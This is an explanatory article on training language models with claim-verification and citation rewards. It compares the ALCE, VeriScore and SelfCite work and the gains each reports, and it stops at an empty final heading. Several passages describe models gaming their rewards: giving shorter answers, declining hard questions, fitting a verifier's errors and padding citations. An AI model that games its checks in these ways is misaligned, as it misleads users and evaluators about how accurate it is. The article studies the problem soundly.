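# Training language models with claim-verification rewards: reported effects on factuality and citation accuracy

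## What is a claim-verification reward, and how are its effects measured?

A claim-verification reward is a training signal for language models. Software splits a model's answer into claims (single checkable statements), compares each claim with evidence, and turns the results into a score. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. The technique is meant to address a familiar weakness of chatbots and search assistants, which mix true and false statements in long, fluent answers. In *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), annotators checked short biographies written by ChatGPT against Wikipedia and found support for 58% of the facts. About 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts, so a single verdict on each sentence would have obscured which facts were supported.

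Two lines of work use such rewards. One checks an answer against the passages it cites, to improve citations. The other checks it against outside evidence, usually Wikipedia or web search results, to reduce errors. Both report gains, but the same kind of software often produces both the reward and the reported score, so a higher score can mean better answers or merely answers that the checker rates highly.

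### One round of training

*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) gives a complete example of the training loop. The model in training writes several answers to a fact-seeking question. A second language model extracts the claims from each answer. Each claim becomes a Google search query, and the titles and snippets of the top results serve as evidence. The second model then acts as the verifier, labeling each claim as supported or unsupported by that evidence. The number of supported claims and the total number of claims determine most of the reward, and the training algorithm makes higher-scoring answers more likely.

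Claim verification slows training unless it is optimized, because training has to wait for a verdict on every answer. The checking software that Chen and colleagues started from took about two minutes per answer. They cut this to under five seconds by running the extraction, searches and verdicts in parallel.

Citation training can verify claims without a separate search for evidence. In *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) gave the model a question together with retrieved passages. They treated each sentence of the model's answer as a claim and checked it against the passages it cited, using an entailment model, a classifier that decides whether one text implies another.

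Developers can train a model on scored answers in several ways. The simplest is rejection sampling, which samples many answers to a question, keeps the one with the highest score, and fine-tunes the model on it as if an expert had written it. Huang and colleagues selected sentence by sentence, so they could keep a good opening even when the sentences after it were bad.

Preference training uses answers that the verifier has already marked as better or worse. Direct preference optimization (DPO) takes pairs of answers and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse one, while limiting how far the model drifts from a reference copy. To build such pairs, Chen and colleagues sampled ten answers per question and picked the pair that differed most in accuracy while having lengths within about 10% of each other. Without the length condition, the better answer tends to be the shorter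 one, and the model learns to be brief. Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) needs only a good or bad label on each answer, not pairs. With both methods, the stored answers become less like what the model would write as training changes it.

Reinforcement learning (RL) avoids this by repeatedly scoring new answers from the current model and updating the model from those scores. Huang and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which trains a second network alongside the model to estimate how much reward to expect. Chen and colleagues used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares answers to the same question. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average. With rewards of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the average is 0.6, so the first two answers become more likely and the last two less likely, with the largest changes for the first and last. Because RL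 keeps sampling new answers, it has many chances to find a kind of answer that scores well for a bad reason.

### Faithfulness and factuality

The two lines of work check different properties. A claim is faithful if it agrees with the sources that the answer cites or the model was given, and factual if it agrees with outside evidence. Suppose an answer states that the Treaty of Paris was signed on September 3, 1783, and cites a passage that covers only the Declaration of Independence of 1776. The claim passes a factuality check because a web search will confirm the date, but it fails a faithfulness check because the cited passage doesn't mention the treaty.

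An answer can also be faithful to the source it cites and still be wrong. Min and colleagues describe an answer from Perplexity, a search engine that writes its replies, which said the director Sajid Nadiadwala won several debut awards for the film *Kick*. A sentence on Wikipedia makes the same claim, but a table on Wikipedia correctly lists only one award, so an answer could cite the sentence as support for a false claim.

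The presence of a citation is also a poor indicator of whether a sentence is supported. In the same analysis of Perplexity, 36.0% of supported sentences and 37.6% of unsupported ones had a citation.

Factuality scores also depend on a source. Min and colleagues define a fact as supported or unsupported by a given body of text, which they distinguish from being true or false in general. A higher factuality score means that more claims agree with Wikipedia, or with the Google results retrieved when the claims were checked.

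### Counting supported claims

If an answer makes T claims and evidence supports S of them, its factual precision is P = S/T and its detail level is S. A model can raise its precision by saying less, because it is easier to get one claim right than fifty. An answer has a precision of 1 in either case, as long as all its claims are supported. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, optimizing for factuality alone made answers much shorter and less detailed.

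The natural remedy is recall, the share of the relevant facts that the answer contains, but nobody has a complete list of the relevant facts for an open question. The usual workaround is to set a target number K of supported claims and define recall R as min(1, S/K), where S is the number of supported claims in the answer. F1@K is the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R, 2PR/(P + R), and is zero when no claim has support. Here is how F1@K behaves with K = 20.

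| Answer | Claims (T) | Supported (S) | Precision | Recall | F1@20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 7 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| Cut down to four safe claims | 4 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Twice as long, equally accurate | 20 | 14 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Very long, half of it unsupported | 60 | 30 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

Precision ranks the four-claim answer first, but F1@20 ranks it last. The final row shows a limit of F1@20. Once an answer has 20 supported claims, extra detail adds no credit, and a long answer with thirty unsupported claims scores almost as well as the more focused answer in the row above.

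F1@K depends heavily on K, so a gain at one K may not hold at another. With K = 10, the original answer in the table would score 0.70 instead of 0.47. *HalluLens* (2025) relays results for a set of long factual questions on which GPT-4 Turbo scores 95.0 out of 100 with K = 64 and 66.4 with K = 178. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision there, 92.8, but scored only 73.5 on F1@64, presumably because its answers contained fewer facts. Researchers set K from the answer lengths that people prefer, as a round number such as 100, or as the median number of claims in the answers of the models being tested. With the median, each model's score depends on which other models are tested.

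### FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore

Three pipelines supply most of these counts, and training papers use them both as rewards and as yardsticks.

FActScore, from Min and colleagues, splits a model-written biography into "atomic facts", each containing one piece of information, and measures the percentage that Wikipedia supports. It does not measure recall, and it excludes prompts the model declines to answer, so a model can raise its score by declining hard ones. In the version with human annotators, the annotators labeled facts unrelated to the person separately, but these facts still counted in the denominator, so padding a biography with them lowered the score.

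Min and colleagues also built an automatic estimator, and the average scores from its best variants were within two points of the human average. ChatGPT judged single facts more accurately than a smaller LLaMA-based estimator did, but its average was often further from the human one because most of its mistakes were accepting unsupported facts. The smaller model's mistakes ran in both directions and largely cancelled out. Errors that cancel do little harm to a benchmark average, but a reward scores one answer at a time, so there is less reason to expect them to cancel in training. A verifier that tends to accept some kind of unsupported claim will train the model to make more claims of that kind.

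SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator of Wei and colleagues at Google (2024), extended the idea beyond biographies and introduced F1@K. It keeps FActScore's extraction prompt almost unchanged, then rewrites vague references so that each claim can be understood on its own, drops claims it judges not worth checking, and looks for evidence through Google Search. Later work often uses this procedure with some parts replaced. *FactAlign* (2024), for example, searched Wikipedia instead of Google to save money. Its counts correlated with SAFE's at 0.93 for supported claims and 0.82 for unsupported claims, so the two methods agree less well on unsupported claims, which a reward is supposed to discourage.

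Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, objected that the two older pipelines extract everything in an answer, including advice, opinions, analogies and hypothetical cases. A pipeline that treats these as factual claims will mark them unsupported. VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, each describing one event or state with the details needed to identify it. It uses neighbouring sentences for context, searches Google for the claim itself, and gives a language model up to ten results.

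Three human raters compared VeriScore's lists of claims with SAFE's and preferred VeriScore's in 93% of 360 judgements. SAFE had extracted such items as "3.2 is a number", and it had cut one remark about a Napoleonic museum into four overlapping claims, each of which would count separately. The comparison flatters VeriScore somewhat, though. To save time and money Song and colleagues left out SAFE's relevance check, the step meant to discard claims that are not worth checking. (They also argue that the check throws out good claims.)

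The meaning of an unsupported label matters more for training. Song and colleagues had people label 320 claims against search results. The evidence supported 55% of the claims, contradicted only 2.8%, and didn't settle the remaining 42% or so, either because the claim was too vague or because no result mentioned part of it. Because contradictions were so rare, the pipeline merges them with the unsettled claims into one category. A model trained on these labels is therefore penalized as much for a true but obscure statement as for an invented one, so it learns to say what a search engine can confirm, which overlaps with what is true but is narrower.

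A VeriScore also depends on the language model that runs the pipeline. Song and colleagues used GPT-4 to extract claims and found that GPT-4o agreed best with human verdicts. Chen and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B during training, and *Only Say What You Know* (2026) used GPT-5. K also differs between papers. Song and colleagues describe it as the median number of extracted claims, while *Only Say What You Know* describes it as the median number of supported claims, which is smaller and so easier to reach.

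### Citation scores with shared names

*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced ALCE, the standard early benchmark for citations. It uses three question-answering datasets and requires a system to answer from retrieved 100-word passages and cite them. An entailment model then checks each whole sentence of the answer against the passages it cites.

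ALCE's citation recall is the share of sentences that have at least one citation and whose cited passages, joined together, entail the whole sentence. Its citation precision is the share of citations that help support their sentences. A citation scores zero if the cited passages together don't support the sentence, or if its own passage can't support the sentence alone and the other cited passages are enough without it. For example, suppose a sentence cites passages 2, 4 and 5. If passage 2 alone does not support the sentence, but 4 and 5 together do, the citation to passage 2 is irrelevant and scores zero.

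ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark of computer-science research questions from real users, measures citation recall and citation precision. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) defines citation recall as the proportion of claims that their citations fully support, and citation precision as the proportion of citations that fully or partially support their claims. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose language model, judges whether the citations support the claims.

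The names "precision" and "recall" are misleading when comparing ALCE with ScholarQA-CS2. In ALCE, recall is the most direct measure of whether citations support the statements, while in ScholarQA-CS2, precision measures whether cited sources support the statements that cite them. The two recall metrics are closely related, although ALCE scores sentences and ScholarQA-CS2 scores claims. The precision metrics differ more. If a sentence states two facts and has one citation, whose passage confirms only the first fact, the citation scores zero under ALCE because the sentence as a whole lacks support. Under ScholarQA-CS2, the same citation earns credit for partial support if the judge treats the sentence as one claim.

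The choice of definition can change a model's citation scores considerably. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) scored the same models under ALCE's definitions of citation precision and recall and under revised versions of both. GPT-3.5-turbo, with an extra step that refined its citations, had a precision of 39.5 under ALCE's definition and 72.3 under the revised one, while its recall hardly differed (23.7 and 26.1). The measured benefit of the refinement step rose from 14.7 points to 25.1.

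*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023) uses human judges and gives credit for partial support only when several citations together support the whole statement and none does so alone.

Precision and recall can also differ widely within one benchmark. If an answer has ten factual sentences, one with a good citation and nine with none, its citation precision is 100% and its citation recall is 10% on both benchmarks. Training that only makes a model cite more often can raise recall substantially without improving how well it chooses sources.

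### What a reported gain has to pass

The weakest evidence for a gain is a better score from the verifier that produced the training reward. Such a score shows that the optimization worked, but not whether the answers are better or have only adapted to the verifier's mistakes. The ALCE results of Huang and colleagues are of this kind, since the same entailment model is used for the reward and for ALCE's citation scores.

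A second automatic verifier is a better check than the one used in training, and the more the two differ, the better the check. Chen and colleagues trained against their fast version of VeriScore and ran the original for the final evaluation. They call this partial evidence against overfitting to one judge. "Partial" seems right, because the two versions share a procedure and a search engine, and so probably make many of the same mistakes.

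The next test is to change the evidence or the task. A model trained to write claims that Google search results support may score lower when its claims are checked against Wikipedia. Similarly, a model that cites well on encyclopedic questions may cite badly on specialist ones. Huang and colleagues tested for this second problem with ExpertQA, a dataset that was not used in training and whose questions require knowledge of fields such as psychology.

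Human labels are stronger still, because a person can notice that a claim is trivial, repeated or beside the point. But they are expensive (Min and colleagues put the cost at four dollars per biography) and noisy. In Song and colleagues' study, three annotators all agreed on 82% of 50 claims. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026), two people labelled 300 claims and agreed on 78%. An improvement of a few points on a small human-labelled sample is therefore weak evidence of a real gain.

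The hardest test is independent reproduction, in which another team retrains the model from the published description. It can reveal that a result depended on one data mixture, an unreported setting, or luck. Amatya and colleagues tried this for five factuality methods, and none reproduced in full. This ranking of the tests is rough, though, because a reproduction scored by an automatic verifier, as theirs mostly was, adds no evidence about how human readers would judge the answers.

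All of these tests need a baseline, and the untrained model is usually the wrong one because most projects fine-tune the model on example answers before applying any reward. Huang and colleagues, for example, found that LLaMA-2-7B cited sources for only a tiny portion of its sentences, even with worked examples in its prompt, so they first trained it to imitate ChatGPT's cited answers. A model that learns to cite, search or keep to a format during this supervised stage often scores far higher, and that gain is not an effect of the reward.

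*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) trains an open model to search the web and write cited reports, and gives scores for the starting model, the supervised stage and the RL stage. On ScholarQA-CS2, citation precision was 53.7 for the starting model with the paper's search tools, 65.3 after supervised training and 88.6 after RL. RL therefore accounts for 23.3 points of the 34.9-point gain, though this is the effect of the whole reward, in which citation checks had only a small weight. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, the score rose from 5.9 to 38.1 after supervised training and to 50.2 after RL, so the supervised stage accounts for 32 of the 44 points gained.

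Even this baseline can include some of the verifier's influence. For their supervised stage, Chen and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question, scored them all with VeriScore, and trained on the one with the highest precision, which is effectively rejection sampling. The RL gain measured from this baseline therefore leaves out whatever the verifier had already contributed.

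## How much did citation rewards improve answers written from supplied passages?

Verification rewards are easiest to try in citation training, because the evidence is already in the prompt. Gao and colleagues supplied no training data with the ALCE benchmark and noted that the shortage of supervised examples made direct training difficult. A reward helps with this shortage because it can score answers that the model writes itself. In the most fully documented test, Huang and colleagues' rewards raised citation scores by 3 to 15 points on two of ALCE's three datasets and by about one point on the third, compared with a model trained only to imitate ChatGPT.

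### The ALCE task and the three rewards

In the usual ALCE set-up, the model receives five numbered passages per question and cites them by putting their numbers in brackets after its statements. Its ASQA questions are factual but ambiguous, so they have several right answers. For "When did the US break away from England?", a full answer gives both the date of independence and the date of the peace treaty. QAMPARI questions call for lists, such as the films in which Gong Li appeared. ELI5 questions are why and how questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", with passages from a filtered web crawl instead of Wikipedia.

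ALCE also scores correctness, using a different method for each dataset. On ASQA it counts how many of the reference short answers appear word for word in the response. On QAMPARI it gives full recall once the response has five correct items. On ELI5 a language model first derives three sub-claims from the reference answer, and the entailment model checks how many the response contains. Without the correctness score, a system could do well by copying the first two sentences of the top passage and citing that passage. Such a system gets almost perfect citation scores but covers too little of the answer to score well on correctness.

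Huang and colleagues turned correctness, citation recall and citation precision into rewards for LLaMA-2-7B, a small open model from 2023. After the model had learned to imitate ChatGPT on about 3,000 questions, spread evenly over the three datasets, they scored its own answers in units of 0.2:

- Each reference item in the answer earns +0.2, and each missing item costs 0.2. The sum lands on the token that ends the answer.
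- Each sentence that its cited passages entail earns +0.2, and any other sentence costs 0.2. This lands on the last token of the sentence.
- Each citation that helps support its sentence earns +0.2, and any other citation costs 0.2. This lands on the citation's closing bracket.

Suppose an answer has three sentences. Three useful citations support the first two, but the third sentence cites one passage that doesn't support it. The answer contains three of the four reference items. It scores 0.4 for correctness, 0.2 for citation recall and 0.4 for citation precision, for a total of 1.0. A holistic reward assigns the whole 1.0 to the last token, so the unsupported sentence is rewarded along with the other two. The fine-grained version puts one penalty on the bad citation's bracket and another at the end of the unsupported sentence, so the training algorithm can locate the errors.

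PPO can use these token-level rewards directly. Huang and colleagues also subtracted a penalty to keep the model from changing too much. The penalty was 0.3 times the log of the ratio of the current model's probability for a token to the starting model's.

Rejection sampling needs a different way to use the detail in fine-grained rewards. The fine-grained version kept eight partial answers at a time, generated two possible next sentences for each, and kept the best eight of the resulting sixteen. The holistic version sampled sixteen complete answers and picked one. Another setup applied PPO after rejection sampling.

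### Results on ALCE

The table gives percentages on the test questions. Every model listed below "Imitation of ChatGPT" starts from that model, so it is the fair baseline for measuring the effect of the rewards.

| Model | ASQA correctness | ASQA citation recall | ASQA citation precision | QAMPARI correctness | QAMPARI citation recall | QAMPARI citation precision | ELI5 correctness | ELI5 citation recall | ELI5 citation precision |
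|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, prompted | 40.0 | 74.7 | 71.0 | 18.3 | 17.7 | 20.6 | 13.5 | 50.9 | 47.6 |
| Imitation of ChatGPT | 35.6 | 74.8 | 68.0 | 17.3 | 18.7 | 18.9 | 12.0 | 49.7 | 45.7 |
| + PPO, holistic | 34.3 | 75.8 | 70.1 | 17.3 | 16.4 | 18.9 | 11.5 | 51.8 | 49.3 |
| + PPO, fine-grained | 36.0 | 76.3 | 72.4 | 18.4 | 17.8 | 19.1 | 11.6 | 51.3 | 51.1 |
| + rejection sampling, holistic | 38.0 | 74.9 | 68.5 | 14.6 | 16.7 | 18.0 | 11.6 | 54.1 | 49.0 |
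| + rejection sampling, fine-grained | 40.1 | 76.7 | 74.4 | 16.1 | 18.6 | 19.5 | 11.7 | 58.8 | 55.0 |
| + both, holistic | 37.3 | 74.9 | 69.4 | 15.0 | 16.8 | 18.1 | 11.2 | 55.6 | 50.6 |
| + both, fine-grained | 40.1 | 77.8 | 76.3 | 16.7 | 19.5 | 20.0 | 11.5 | 60.9 | 60.2 |

Most of the improvement over the raw model came from training it to imitate ChatGPT's answers. With only worked examples in its prompt, LLaMA-2-7B had a citation recall of 14.1 on ASQA. Imitation training raised this to 74.8, level with ChatGPT, and the best reward training added another 3 points. The same reward training helped more on ELI5, where it added 11 points of citation recall and almost 15 of citation precision.

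Fine-grained rewards beat holistic ones in nearly every comparison. An exception was citation recall on ELI5 under PPO, which was slightly higher with the holistic reward. The advantage of fine-grained rewards was larger with rejection sampling than with PPO, and rejection sampling also produced better citations than PPO on ASQA and ELI5.

However, fine-grained PPO lowered citation recall on QAMPARI from 18.7 to 17.8 and claim recall on ELI5 from 12.0 to 11.6. Every training method in the table lowered claim recall on ELI5, and the model with the best citations scored two points below ChatGPT on that measure. Huang and colleagues report that this model improved on ChatGPT by an average of 10.6% on ELI5, but that figure averages the relative changes in three scores, so large citation gains outweigh a loss of about 14% in claim recall.

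Huang and colleagues suspect that results on QAMPARI were weak because the prose answers of the other two datasets crowded out its lists in the training mixture. When they trained a separate model for each dataset, the combined method raised QAMPARI citation recall from 16.1 to 21.4, a much better result than with the mixture.

They also removed rewards one group at a time, using fine-grained rejection sampling and a separate model per dataset. With only the correctness reward, citation recall on ASQA was 49.5, compared with 77.7 with all three rewards and 69.3 before any reward training. With only the citation rewards, citation recall rose to 79.4, but correctness on QAMPARI fell from 17.5 to 12.6. So the correctness reward in the full method mainly keeps the model from improving its citations by giving less complete answers. That reward depends on reference answers, which developers have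 for question-answering datasets but seldom for real users' questions.

Retrieval limits how many answers the model can get right, since the five passages contained 58% of the reference answers on ASQA, 21% on QAMPARI and 9% on ELI5. Huang and colleagues therefore rescored correctness using only the answers that the passages contained. The combined method raised this score from 67.7 to 74.1 on ASQA but lowered it from 70.0 to 67.9 on QAMPARI. On ELI5 it stayed at 92.6, although the model's citations improved.

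The ELI5 results also show why citation quality and correctness can diverge. ChatGPT's answers contained 13.5% of the reference sub-claims, but the passages contained only 9.1%, so some of its correct statements must have come from memory, and no citation to the passages can support them. Rewarding supported sentences discourages such statements, which may explain the steady loss of claim recall.

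Huang and colleagues read 30 answers from the best model and sorted the citation errors. The percentages they give fit a total of 19 errors. Twelve were misreadings, in which the model distorted one passage or drew a false connection between several. In one, the model listed "Kiske" as a band that the singer Michael Kiske had joined, when the passage gave it as the title of his album. Six were redundant citations, often attached to a statement the model made from memory when no passage was relevant. Only one was a mix-up of passage numbers, which suggests the model had learned the mechanics of citation. An entailment model can catch the misreadings only if it interprets the passages correctly itself.

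### Would a human reader see the gain?

For the rejection-sampling rows of the results table, Huang and colleagues used TRUE, an 11-billion-parameter entailment model, to compute both the training rewards and the test scores. Those rows therefore cannot show a gain under any other verifier. Huang and colleagues also tested the model on ExpertQA, which has different questions, but they still checked support automatically.

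PPO is a partial exception because, to save time, its rewards came from a smaller entailment model, while the results were still tested with TRUE. Fine-grained PPO alone raised ASQA citation recall by 1.5 points and citation precision by 4.4 points, so those gains carried over from one classifier to another. However, both classifiers apply the same definitions, and the larger gains came from rejection sampling.

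An experiment in the original ALCE paper gives some idea of how much to discount the reported gains. Gao and colleagues sampled four ChatGPT answers per question and kept the one with the highest automatic citation recall, which is rejection sampling without the fine-tuning. They then had people judge the citations.

| Effect of choosing the best of four answers | Automatic gain | Gain according to people |
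|---|---|---|
| ASQA citation recall | 8.6 | 4.6 |
| ASQA citation precision | 6.4 | 5.3 |
| ELI5 citation recall | 10.2 | 8.9 |
| ELI5 citation precision | 10.2 | 8.2 |

Human raters confirmed between about half and nine-tenths of each gain. For answers that had not been selected by score, the automatic and human figures differed by no more than about two points, so the selection caused the gap. Huang and colleagues searched over more candidates and then trained on the highest-scoring ones, so the verifier's mistakes had more room to accumulate. Their ELI5 gains are probably large enough to remain meaningful after a similar reduction, but the 3-point gain in citation recall on ASQA might become too small for a reader to notice.

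*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a DeepMind system built on the 280-billion-parameter model Gopher. It answers a question with a claim and a word-for-word quote from a page found through Google Search. Its reward was based on human judgments instead of an entailment check. Raters compared pairs of answers and marked whether each was plausible and whether its quote was enough to show that the whole answer was true. A smaller model was trained on about 33,000 rated pairs to predict the raters' preferences, and its predictions served as the reward.

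Menick and colleagues used the reward both for RL and for choosing the best of many sampled answers. The table shows the percentage of answers that raters found both plausible and supported. The questions came from filtered subsets of Natural Questions (short factual queries) and ELI5.

| GopherCite version | Natural Questions | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised stage, one answer | 50.4 | 36.4 |
| After RL, one answer | 60.9 | 46.3 |
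| Supervised stage, best of 64 | 80.0 | 57.9 |
| After RL, best of many | 74.8 (of 64) | 66.9 (of 16) |

RL added about 10 points on both Natural Questions and ELI5, but this gain is uncertain because the samples were small. Raters covered 115 and 121 questions, the 90% margins are around ±7.5 points, and the intervals before and after RL overlap. Selecting from 64 answers improved results far more, but required 64 times as much sampling. With selection, adding RL seemed to help on ELI5 and hurt on Natural Questions.

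GopherCite also used the reward to choose which questions to answer. When it declined any question whose best answer scored below a threshold, it attempted 70% of the questions in Natural Questions, and more than 90% of those answers were good.

On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions, GopherCite's answers were often plausible and supported but rarely true. Almost any claim has a supporting document somewhere, sometimes one about a fictional world. The reward model received only the quote, not the rest of the page, so it could not detect quotes that misled by omission.

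### Training a model to refuse

None of the ALCE scores reward a model for saying that the passages don't contain an answer, and a model can raise its correctness on ALCE by answering from memory. Song, Sim and colleagues (2024) treat this as a flaw in *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions*. They call a question unanswerable if the supplied documents entail none of its reference claims, and they count refusal as the right response to such a question. Their Trust-Score averages three F1 scores: one for answering and refusing at the right times, one for correctness over the claims that the documents contain, and one that combines ALCE's citation precision and recall.

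Trust-Align trains models by applying DPO to about 19,000 pairs of answers. GPT-4 wrote the preferred answers by combining reference claims with their citations, and for unanswerable questions the preferred answer was a refusal. The rejected answers came from a LLaMA-2-7B model fine-tuned on the source datasets. That model made errors on about 40,000 of 70,000 prompts, and the team ranked the bad answers by severity and kept the worst half. The severity score includes one minus ALCE citation precision and one minus ALCE citation recall, so the verifier used in the test also helped choose the training data. It had less influence than in Huang and colleagues' work because it helped select only the rejected answers.

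The main comparison is with FRONT, an earlier method for training models to cite. With LLaMA-3-8B, Trust-Align scored 12.6 points higher on ASQA, 36.0 on QAMPARI and 17.7 on ELI5. Much of the gain came from refusing questions that the documents didn't answer. FRONT answered at least 99% of the questions on every dataset, although the documents lacked an answer to 36% of the ASQA questions and more than 70% of those in QAMPARI and ELI5. On ELI5, the refusal component of the score accounts for 15.2 of the 17.7 points.

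The fair baseline is the same model after supervised training on its own, which Song, Sim and colleagues also report. Against that, the gains in Trust-Score for LLaMA-3-8B fall to 2.8 points on ASQA, 4.0 on QAMPARI and 0.04 on ELI5. The citation component improved more:

| LLaMA-3-8B | ASQA citation F1 | ASQA questions answered | QAMPARI citation F1 | QAMPARI questions answered | ELI5 citation F1 | ELI5 questions answered |
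|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONT | 66.1 | 99% | 20.4 | 100% | 44.7 | 100% |
| Supervised stage only | 81.0 | 69% | 48.0 | 24% | 46.9 | 24% |
| Trust-Align (DPO) | 88.3 | 56% | 58.8 | 22% | 50.2 | 16% |

The citation score apparently covers only the questions a model answers, since the untrained LLaMA-3-8B reached a citation F1 of 86.5 on ASQA while answering 1.5% of the questions. A model can therefore raise its score just by declining hard questions. On ASQA, DPO cut the share of questions answered from 69% to 56% (64% were answerable), so some of the 7-point citation gain may come from answering fewer hard questions. On QAMPARI, the share hardly changed and citation F1 still rose by almost 11 points, which is better evidence that DPO improved the citations themselves.

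Across nine models from three families, DPO beat supervised training on citation F1 in 25 of 27 combinations of model and dataset. The exceptions were the two smallest Qwen models on ASQA.

### A reward with no separate verifier

An entailment model can be wrong about support, and a developer has to find or train one. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, do without it. Their reward comes from the probabilities of the model that wrote the answer. If a citation is necessary, deleting the cited sentences from the document should make the statement less likely. If it is sufficient, the statement should stay likely when the cited sentences are all that remain. The two measures add up to a simple difference:

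reward = log p(statement | cited sentences only) − log p(statement | document without the cited sentences)

Suppose a statement's log-probability is −10 with the full document, −11 with only the cited sentences and −30 with those sentences removed. Removing the cited sentences lowers the log-probability by 20 and keeping only them lowers it by 1, so the reward is 20 − 1 = 19. A citation to an irrelevant paragraph would score below zero, because the statement would be about as likely without that paragraph and much less likely with only that paragraph.

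Chuang and colleagues started from LongCite-8B, a version of Llama-3.1-8B that other researchers had fine-tuned to cite individual sentences in long documents. For each statement, they sampled ten alternative citations and kept the one with the highest reward. They trained the model to prefer these improved citations over its original ones using SimPO, a variant of DPO that doesn't require a reference copy of the model. The training set had only 2,000 prompts.

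Chuang and colleagues measured the effect on LongBench-Cite, a benchmark for questions about long documents, where GPT-4o judges whether the cited text supports each statement. The benchmark's average citation F1 was 73.8 for LongCite-8B, 77.5 when the best of ten candidate citations was chosen, 77.9 after SimPO training, and 79.1 with both. Answer correctness barely changed (69.6 before SimPO and 69.8 after). GPT-4o had no part in the reward, so these gains appeared on a measure separate from it, unlike the rejection-sampling results on ALCE. The gains are still modest, because a rerun alone can change the score by about 2 points. LongCite-8B scored 72.0 in its creators' own evaluation and 73.8 when Chuang and colleagues reran it.

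SelfCite also shows a model exploiting a flaw in its training data. The highest-scoring citations tended to be slightly longer, so a model trained on the raw pairs could learn to cite more text instead of better text. Chuang and colleagues prevented this by adding random nearby sentences to the shorter, rejected citations until the lengths matched. On HotpotQA, one of the benchmark's five datasets, SimPO with this balancing raised F1 from 64.1 to 71.5. Without it, F1 fell to 60.5, below the starting model's score, and the average citation grew from 84 tokens to 153. When the model was trained on 8,000 examples instead of 2,000, citations grew to 195 tokens and almost all of the gain disappeared.

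A deeper limitation is that SelfCite's reward is designed to measure which text led the model to write a statement, which can differ from the text that supports it. If the model misreads a passage, the false statement still depends on that passage, so citing it should score well. Huang and colleagues found that misreadings made up most of the remaining errors in their trained model, and SelfCite's reward has no obvious way to penalize them. The reward may also be too low for a good citation if the model has memorized the statement, because the statement remains likely when the cited text is removed.

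### Reinforcement learning since 2025

Newer work has mostly moved from PPO to GRPO, and many of its citation rewards check less than Huang and colleagues' did. *RAG-RL* (2025) compares the cited passages with a list of correct ones, multiplies the share found by 5, and has a separate factor of 2 for incorrect citations. This takes little compute and needs no verifier, but it doesn't check whether the passage supports the sentence before the citation. Shao and colleagues had a language model grade the support for each claim when they trained DR Tulu.

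*Progressive Training for Explainable Citation-Grounded Dialogue* (2026), which covers English and Hindi conversations, uses a reward that adds 5 points for a correct citation and subtracts 5 for a wrong one. The largest penalty, 10 points, is for a citation number higher than the number of passages supplied. The paper labels this hallucination, a much narrower use of the word than usual, since a model can avoid the penalty and still misstate every passage it cites.

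*Can Group Relative Policy Optimization Improve Thai Legal Reasoning and Question Answering?* (2025) repeated Huang and colleagues' ablation in Thai with a different algorithm, GRPO. It reports that on questions like those in training, GRPO with only a citation reward raised citation F1 by 56% over the baseline but still produced the worst citations of all the GRPO variants. The coverage and consistency of the answers fell below the baseline, and on a separate set of tax questions the method showed a 10% loss. In the LLaMA-2 ablation, by contrast, citation rewards alone gave the best citation recall on ASQA and ELI5 and lowered only correctness. In the Thai experiment, the answer-quality reward seems to have been necessary even for good citations.

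*MCite-RL* (2026) extends citation rewards to questions about images and other visual sources. It compares its method with VRAG-RL, a competing RL method run without a citation reward. The baseline's citation precision rose slowly during training and levelled off early, while the version with citation rewards kept improving, on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of data. RL on answers alone therefore improves citation a little, and an explicit citation reward improves it more. The paper also treats a fall in the model's entropy (the spread of its probabilities over possible next words) as a sign of more robust answers, but lower entropy only shows that the model has become more certain, which can happen even when its citations are bad.

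The gains below come from benchmarks with different definitions, so the sizes of the gains are not comparable. The last column is a better guide to how much can be concluded from each one.

| Work | Source of the reward | Baseline | Gain | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menick and colleagues (GopherCite) | Model of human preferences | Supervised stage | About 10 points more answers rated plausible and supported, from RL alone | Human raters, 115 to 121 questions per set |
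| Huang and colleagues | Entailment checks plus reference answers | Imitation of ChatGPT | 3 to 15 points on citation scores for ASQA and ELI5, about 1 on QAMPARI | Same definitions as the reward, and the same entailment model for rejection sampling |
| Song, Sim and colleagues (Trust-Align, LLaMA-3-8B) | Pairs with GPT-4 answers preferred, and rejected answers ranked partly by ALCE scores | Supervised stage | 3 to 11 points of citation F1, with fewer questions answered | ALCE's citation scores |
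| Chuang and colleagues (SelfCite) | Change in the model's own probabilities when cited text is removed or isolated | LongCite-8B | 4.1 points of citation F1, or 5.3 with selection at answer time | GPT-4o, which had no part in the reward |
| *Can Group Relative Policy Optimization Improve Thai Legal Reasoning and Question Answering?* | Citation reward only | The paper's baseline model | 56% higher citation F1 on familiar questions, 10% loss on tax questions | Citation F1 on a Thai legal benchmark |
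| *MCite-RL* | Citation rewards in RL | VRAG-RL without a citation reward | Higher citation precision throughout training | Citation precision on familiar and unfamiliar data |

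## How much did preference training on factual precision improve long answers?

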